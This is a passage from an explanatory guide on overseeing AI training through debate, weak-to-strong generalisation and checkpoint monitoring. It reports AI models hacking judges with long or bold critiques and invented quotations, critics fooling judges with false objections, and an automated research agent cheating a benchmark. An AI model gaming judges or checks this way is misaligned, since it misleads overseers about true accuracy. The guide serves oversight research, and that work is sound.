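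Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs with no length limit on critiques, he won almost every debate by writing very long ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, he used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

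Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because the developer discards his critiques after training and keeps only Alice's ability to write solutions. But if Bob can get correct solutions rejected as easily as wrong ones, the judge performs at chance and Alice has no incentive to write correct ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and he improved only slowly. He learned to classify solutions accurately when that was his only task, so his difficulty was persuading the judge.

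Several simpler changes didn't work. Alice hacked the judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side than when it saw one, although comparing is usually easier for a judge. A fixed critic, meaning one that didn't learn during training, was no better than no critic. This limits what a developer can infer from a good result with a fixed critic, such as the result Elasky and colleagues reported.

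Debate looked less promising in other 2026 experiments. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar project by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. They suspect the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve and judge most of them before training.

A developer can look for such weaknesses before paying for a training run. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes sampling several arguments from a debater and keeping the one that does best with the judge. Choosing from ten arguments was enough to reveal judge hacking in some cases. The test can miss tactics the model would almost never try before training but could learn during it.

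### Learning more than the labels contain

Critics try to improve the verdicts, whereas *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses flawed verdicts as training labels and relies on the model to infer the intended task. For example, a capable model may already have learned a lot about what makes code correct, so the labels only need to indicate that the developer wants correct code.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured success as

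gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

A student's score is the share of the gap it closes between its teacher's performance and the performance it would reach if trained on true labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On the task closest to oversight, predicting which chatbot response people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

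The kind of errors in the training labels matters as much as their number. Burns and colleagues gave student models sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. The students could largely ignore random errors, but they learned errors that followed an easy-to-learn pattern. Longer training could also make the students worse, because they began to copy their teacher's mistakes.

A student model can't learn the correct rule from labels that are at chance, because that rule and its exact opposite fit the labels equally well. If 40% of the labels are wrong at random, a student with enough examples can still find the rule that fits the other 60%.

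Burns and colleagues also used chess puzzles to test training models only on easy tasks, where judges may still be reliable. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but not on the hardest ones. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on harder ones, so the approach can work, but developers can't assume it will.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theories in which a student beats its teacher because it can represent more, has stronger constraints on what it learns, or stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. In all of them, the student can recover only information about the task that its labels or earlier training contain.

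More recent results are much better, at least on small models. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and trains the student only on those. Students trained this way did almost as well on general knowledge, mathematics and chess as students trained on true labels. The method depends on some labels being more trustworthy than others, so it can't help if the teacher is guessing on every item.

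Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, using methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 97% in another five days. Their best method recovered 94% on new mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks, but produced no significant improvement on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

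The agents could submit each idea for a score based on true answers, but a developer may not have true answers for the tasks that need oversight. Some agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, and Anthropic disqualified that entry. Anthropic chose the teacher partly because it performed better than random, so even the 97% result doesn't measure what happens when labels are no better than chance.

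### Watching a training run

Before training starts, the developer should set aside problems with known answers and keep them out of the training data. These problems should resemble the training problems in subject and difficulty, including the hard ones where judge hacking is most likely. At regular checkpoints, the model answers them, and the developer plots its true accuracy alongside the reward from the judge.

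| Reward | True accuracy | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat | Test the judge on the model's current outputs |
| Rising | Falling | Stop, and go back to the best checkpoint |
| Falling, with a critic | Flat or falling | Check whether the critic is getting sound outputs rejected |

With 200 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gain from debate in the DeepMind experiment. Using the same problems at every checkpoint makes the comparison between checkpoints more precise. If the model's result changes on 10% of 1,000 problems between two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10/1,000), or one percentage point.

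A reasonable stopping rule is to end the run when accuracy is at least two standard errors below its best value at two checkpoints in a row. The developer should set the rule before the run, since it is tempting to continue while the reward is still rising. The best checkpoint will look slightly better than it is because the developer chose it for its score, so its final test should use a separate set of problems.

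Agreement with the judge is a poor substitute for true accuracy in deciding when to stop training. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered about ten percentage points more of the gap when they stopped according to true labels rather than weak ones. Accuracy on the training problems can also mislead. In one of Wang's runs, the share of correct answers rose by 13 points when the model sampled its answers at random, but by only 0.4 points when it always gave its most likely answer. The model had become more consistent without clearly learning to solve more problems.

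The developer also needs to retest the judge on outputs from the current model, because flaws planted before training may not resemble those the model has since learned to hide. With 200 sound and 200 flawed outputs, the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate has a standard error of at most five points. If the measured gap has shrunk to about ten points, the judge may already be at chance. Human judges shouldn't know whether an output comes from before or after training, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

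An automatic detector needs the same test. Wen and colleagues tried one that had almost perfectly recognised when another model was writing deliberately flawed code. It did no better than chance on the errors their own model had learned through training.

### When nobody has the true answers

Some tasks, such as open-ended research or judging an essay's quality, may have no set of problems with known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for ground truth and keeping it out of training. If the training judge approves more and more outputs while the stronger judge does not, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both approve more, the model may have improved, or it may have found an error that the judges share. Using a stronger judge from a different model family makes a shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

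Experts can also investigate a small sample of outputs at each checkpoint, with far more time and evidence than the training judge has. This detects only large changes. With 50 outputs per checkpoint, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 55% is only about two standard errors. The experts must also perform above chance when they have enough time, which the developer should confirm by testing them on older problems that have since been resolved.

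Another option is to run the same training on a related task with known answers and see how long accuracy keeps rising. A developer training a model to write research proposals might use questions whose experiments have finished but whose results the model hasn't seen. The point where accuracy peaks gives a rough limit on how long to train on the real task. That limit may be too high, because judge hacking can start sooner on the real task if the judge is weaker there or the model succeeds less often.

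If experts with extra time also perform at chance and no related task has known answers, the developer can't tell whether more training is improving the model or only making it more persuasive. Even a steady rise in the judge's approval is then no reason to continue training.
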